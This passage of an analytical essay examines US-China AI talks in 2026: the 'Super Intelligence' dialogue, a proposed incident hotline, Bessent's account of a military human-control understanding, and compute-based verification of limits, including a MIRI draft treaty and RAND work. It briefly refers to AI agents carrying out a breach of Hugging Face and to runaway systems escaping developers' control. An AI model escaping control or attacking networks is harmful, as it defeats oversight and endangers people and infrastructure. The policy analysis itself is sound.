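Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. According to the American fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to set up a channel for "SI incidents".

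China's government uses a different name for the talks. Its statement of 26 September called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", and a spokesperson later referred to them as an inter-governmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The White House says both sides agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Chinese accounts of Xi's remarks have kept "artificial intelligence". The difference matters because most researchers use superintelligence to mean a system that does not exist yet, so a Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an ordinary agent that breaks into a bank is an "SI incident".

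### What happened in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the coming summit in Shenzhen was supposed to advance the dialogue.

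Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November. If the exchange promised in September meant a conversation between the leaders, as The Korea Times supposed, it took place. It is unclear whether officials also held a working session. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) mentions neither a session nor the incident channel. It says only that Xi called for more communication and coordination against AI's safety risks, and for AI to remain under human control. On the same day, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two sides had not yet settled how the channel would work.

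The only new result was an understanding on military AI, which Bessent described to CNBC the next day. According to the Reuters account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

These are quite different rules. Many warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. A rule about any military decision would seem to forbid this, while a rule about major actions would allow it. Neither version specifies how much a human has to do. An officer who approves a hundred targets an hour on a machine's advice is hardly making the decisions, though involved in each one. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*,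 Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, similarly worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations.

VOA also reports that the understanding does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Xinhua's account supports a general commitment to human control but does not mention military decisions, so for now Bessent's statement is the only evidence for that part. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work.

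### What the incident channel still lacks

An emergency channel is useful only if the government at one end knows about an incident to report. The Hugging Face breach shows how hard it could be to learn of one quickly, since the attack had ended a week before OpenAI worked out whose agents had done it. No general federal law requires American AI companies to tell Washington about such events quickly. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the reports go to a state office. If OpenAI had taken the full 15 days in July, its report would have arrived 24 days after the attack began. China requires network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, so Beijing can learn of them sooner than Washington, though it may not want to pass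 on what it learns.

The two governments also need a threshold for sending a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear in September which incidents would qualify and what each side would have to tell the other. If the threshold is too low, officials may miss a serious incident among the many reports of misbehaving software, but if it covers only catastrophes, the warning will come too late to prevent a misunderstanding. A threshold based on where harm could occur might be more practical. Each government would have to report any AI system that had escaped its developer's control and could reach networks in the other country, even if it had done little damage so far.

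Secrecy is harder to deal with. To stop an escaped agent, the receiving government would want to know what the agent can do and which software flaws it uses, but the same information would help that government attack other networks or build a similar agent. The Cold War hotline avoided this problem because a leader could explain a military movement without describing how the weapons worked. A government giving a warning about an AI agent could perhaps name the networks at risk and the addresses from which the agent was operating, without describing the agent's methods. The receiving government could then block the agent, though it would find it harder to check whether the warning was true.

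A government told over a hotline that a runaway AI system caused an attack would have reason to check, because a state that had attacked deliberately could make the same claim. This excuse becomes more believable as real accidents become more common. Both governments would benefit from an agreed way to support such a claim, for example by letting a few trusted specialists examine the AI system's records, but that would require them to reveal more than they would in a phone call.

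A channel between two governments also cannot cover everyone who might cause an incident. Brookings lists open models among the questions the talks have to settle, along with China's access to American models and the role of chip controls. If someone in a third country altered a Chinese open-weight model and lost control of it, Beijing might know no more about the incident than Washington.

### Whether the record amounts to restraint

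Most of the record is not restraint, because neither side accepted a limit in exchange for the other accepting one. The Bletchley Declaration and the UN bodies are ways to discuss the danger, and the September agreement is a way to communicate about accidents. All of them allow each side to build the most powerful AI it can as fast as it can.

The statements on human control come closer to shared restraint because they limit how a state may use AI. But the United States accepted the nuclear limit two years before China did, so it was not holding back in exchange for Chinese restraint. The military understanding of November 2026 might qualify if the two governments wrote it down and defined its terms. Until then, each can interpret it to permit whatever its armed forces already do.

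Neither government has acted as if it had accepted a limit on AI development. Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Trump told the summit there that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, and Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had nothing to do with competition. Bessent also argued that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two countries' arrangement is best described as an early and incomplete form of crisis communication.

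That may be most of what the two sides can get, and Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US official, thinks it is. Researchers at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank with ties to China's security ministry, have proposed that the two sides begin with shared terms for AI risks. Shared terms would help with the threshold problem, because a duty to report a "loss of control" means nothing until both sides know what the phrase covers. Defining them could also expose disagreements early. By "loss of control", American specialists usually mean a system that its developers can no longer stop, while a Chinese official might include a chatbot that evades censorship.

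In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao Qian (2026), a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is more hopeful than McGuire and thinks practical cooperation should go on alongside the competition. The two views are closer than they look, since other Chinese scholars who favour cooperation also propose modest steps, such as joint exercises for AI emergencies. They differ more over whether small steps would lead to anything larger. The hotline of 1963 came shortly before the test-ban treaty, but the treaty was possible because each side could detect most tests from a distance.

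### What outsiders can see

Verifying a limit on AI development would start with computing hardware, because the other inputs are much easier to hide. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips at one site or a few connected sites. Satellites can detect the buildings, cooling equipment and electrical substations, while heat and power consumption roughly indicate how much of a site is in use. New chips are also fairly easy to trace, because so few companies can make them.

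How much this helps depends on where the limit is. States could set the limit as a number of arithmetic operations, since the number used to train a model is roughly measurable. The largest known training runs passed 10²⁶ operations in early 2025. The following figures assume Nvidia H100 chips that run at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second during training and draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling.

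| Chips | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 5 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | 29 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 3 days | 9½ months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 7 hours | 29 days |

A state would need a site that uses as much electricity as a small city to break a limit of 10²⁶ within a month, but a building that looks like an ordinary office from above would be enough to break a limit of 10²⁴ in the same time.

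Outsiders can't see algorithms. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability by two-thirds every year, a system that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 10²⁴ in a little over four years. A limit on computing that was easy to check when states signed it would then permit the systems they had meant to prevent. States could lower the limit each year, but each lower limit would be harder to check.

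Satellites also can't show what a data centre is used for. The same chips can train a new model, answer customers' questions or run thousands of copies of an existing model to do AI research. The last use may be the most dangerous, if it is how a state would gain a runaway lead, and from outside it looks like a busy commercial service.

### Why dual use is a problem for arms control

*The Manhattan Trap* draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who explain why arms control suffers when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and if the technology is also widespread, they see a great deal that has nothing to do with the agreement. States therefore face a choice between inspections too weak to catch cheating and inspections too intrusive to accept, and for some technologies there is no workable level in between.

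The naval powers were able to limit battleships by treaty in 1922 because battleships had no civilian use and a rival could count them in harbour. AI is harder to limit because it also has civilian uses, and its military uses are hard to detect from outside. An inspector who wanted to be sure that a Chinese data centre was not developing military AI might have to examine the code running on it, and would then see the secrets of every company that rented space there.

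Vaynman and Volpe propose a cartel of states and firms as an alternative. In business, a cartel is a group of producers who agree to restrict supply. In AI, the members would be those that already control the leading models or the chips, and they could jointly decide who else got them and on what conditions. Checking would be less intrusive because members would mostly track where chips and models went, not what each data centre did with them. Companies would also have a reason to join, since a cartel protects their position.

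However, cartels tend to break down because each member can profit by selling more than its share. Nvidia would be similarly tempted to sell to China, and a Chinese company that released a leading model as open weights could undo the restriction for everyone. Beijing would see a cartel that excluded China as the existing American controls under a new name, but including China would require Washington to share control over chips that it now tries to deny to Chinese buyers. Limiting the number of competitors would not by itself slow down those who remained, so a cartel makes more sense if the spread of AI is a greater worry than a race between its leaders. Middle powers would also have little say in it.

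### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put those between 10²² and 10²⁴ under supervision, without distinguishing military AI from civilian AI. The United States and China would lead the coalition. Countries could keep using existing models.

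This avoids Vaynman and Volpe's first problem, because inspectors no longer need to know what a model is for, only how much computing went into it. But the ban would also stop a great deal of harmless work. The draft would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek's V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the usual estimate.

A limit this low also requires very thorough monitoring. The draft would cover any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would fit in a large cupboard. This threshold is consistent with the figures above, since a cluster of that size would take five years to reach the limit. But inspectors would have to find every larger cluster. Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China differ by the equivalent of about 1.3 million H100s, and a thousand H100s could exceed the limit in a month. An honest inventory would also require China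 to disclose its smuggled chips, so the United States would probably have to promise not to punish anyone for them.

Because better algorithms could make any computing limit obsolete, the draft would also ban research that moves towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban is the draft's most intrusive part. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews, informants and intelligence, because a new algorithm may exist only in a few researchers' heads, without the electricity bills and worn hardware that a training run leaves behind. Members could answer serious violations with sanctions or, in extreme cases, by sabotaging or destroying the hardware, even in a country that had never joined. The treaty would then depend on the same kind of threat as MAIM, though with a limit everyone knew in advance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such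 an agreement does not yet exist.

### How far the technology for checking has come

Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND and elsewhere examined less ambitious rules in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (July 2025). They asked how a state could confirm that a rival was following agreed rules without learning the rival's secrets, and considered only AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One such rule might be that nobody deploys a powerful model widely before testing it for dangers to international security.

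They describe six largely independent ways to check. One uses security features built into the chips, and two use monitoring devices that inspectors would attach to the hardware. The other three depend on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. A cheater would have to defeat all six, and a state that distrusted one, such as security features in an American-designed chip, could rely more on the others.

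An attached device could, for instance, record a coded fingerprint of the data passing between chips. The operator would later have to show which calculations produced it by repeating randomly chosen pieces of work on a computer both sides trusted. A small sample could be enough. If 5 percent of a data centre's work went into forbidden training, a random sample of 59 pieces would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one piece of that training. The trusted computer could report only whether the work followed the rules, so inspectors would never see the model.

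This is the most promising answer to Vaynman and Volpe, because it would let inspectors look closely while learning fewer secrets. But it is still mostly a plan. Baker and colleagues stress that engineers have yet to build or seriously test many of the devices, and a government would want to be sure that a rival's experts could not fool the devices. The method also works only in data centres that inspectors know about. Finding the others would take chip records and ordinary spying.

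A limit near 10²⁶ operations, applied to declared sites and backed by a shared inventory of chips, is therefore much closer to being verifiable than the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴. But the higher limit would allow more dangerous models, and better algorithms would make it ineffective within several years. Either government could start preparing without an agreement by funding the monitoring devices now and inviting the other's engineers to try to break them.
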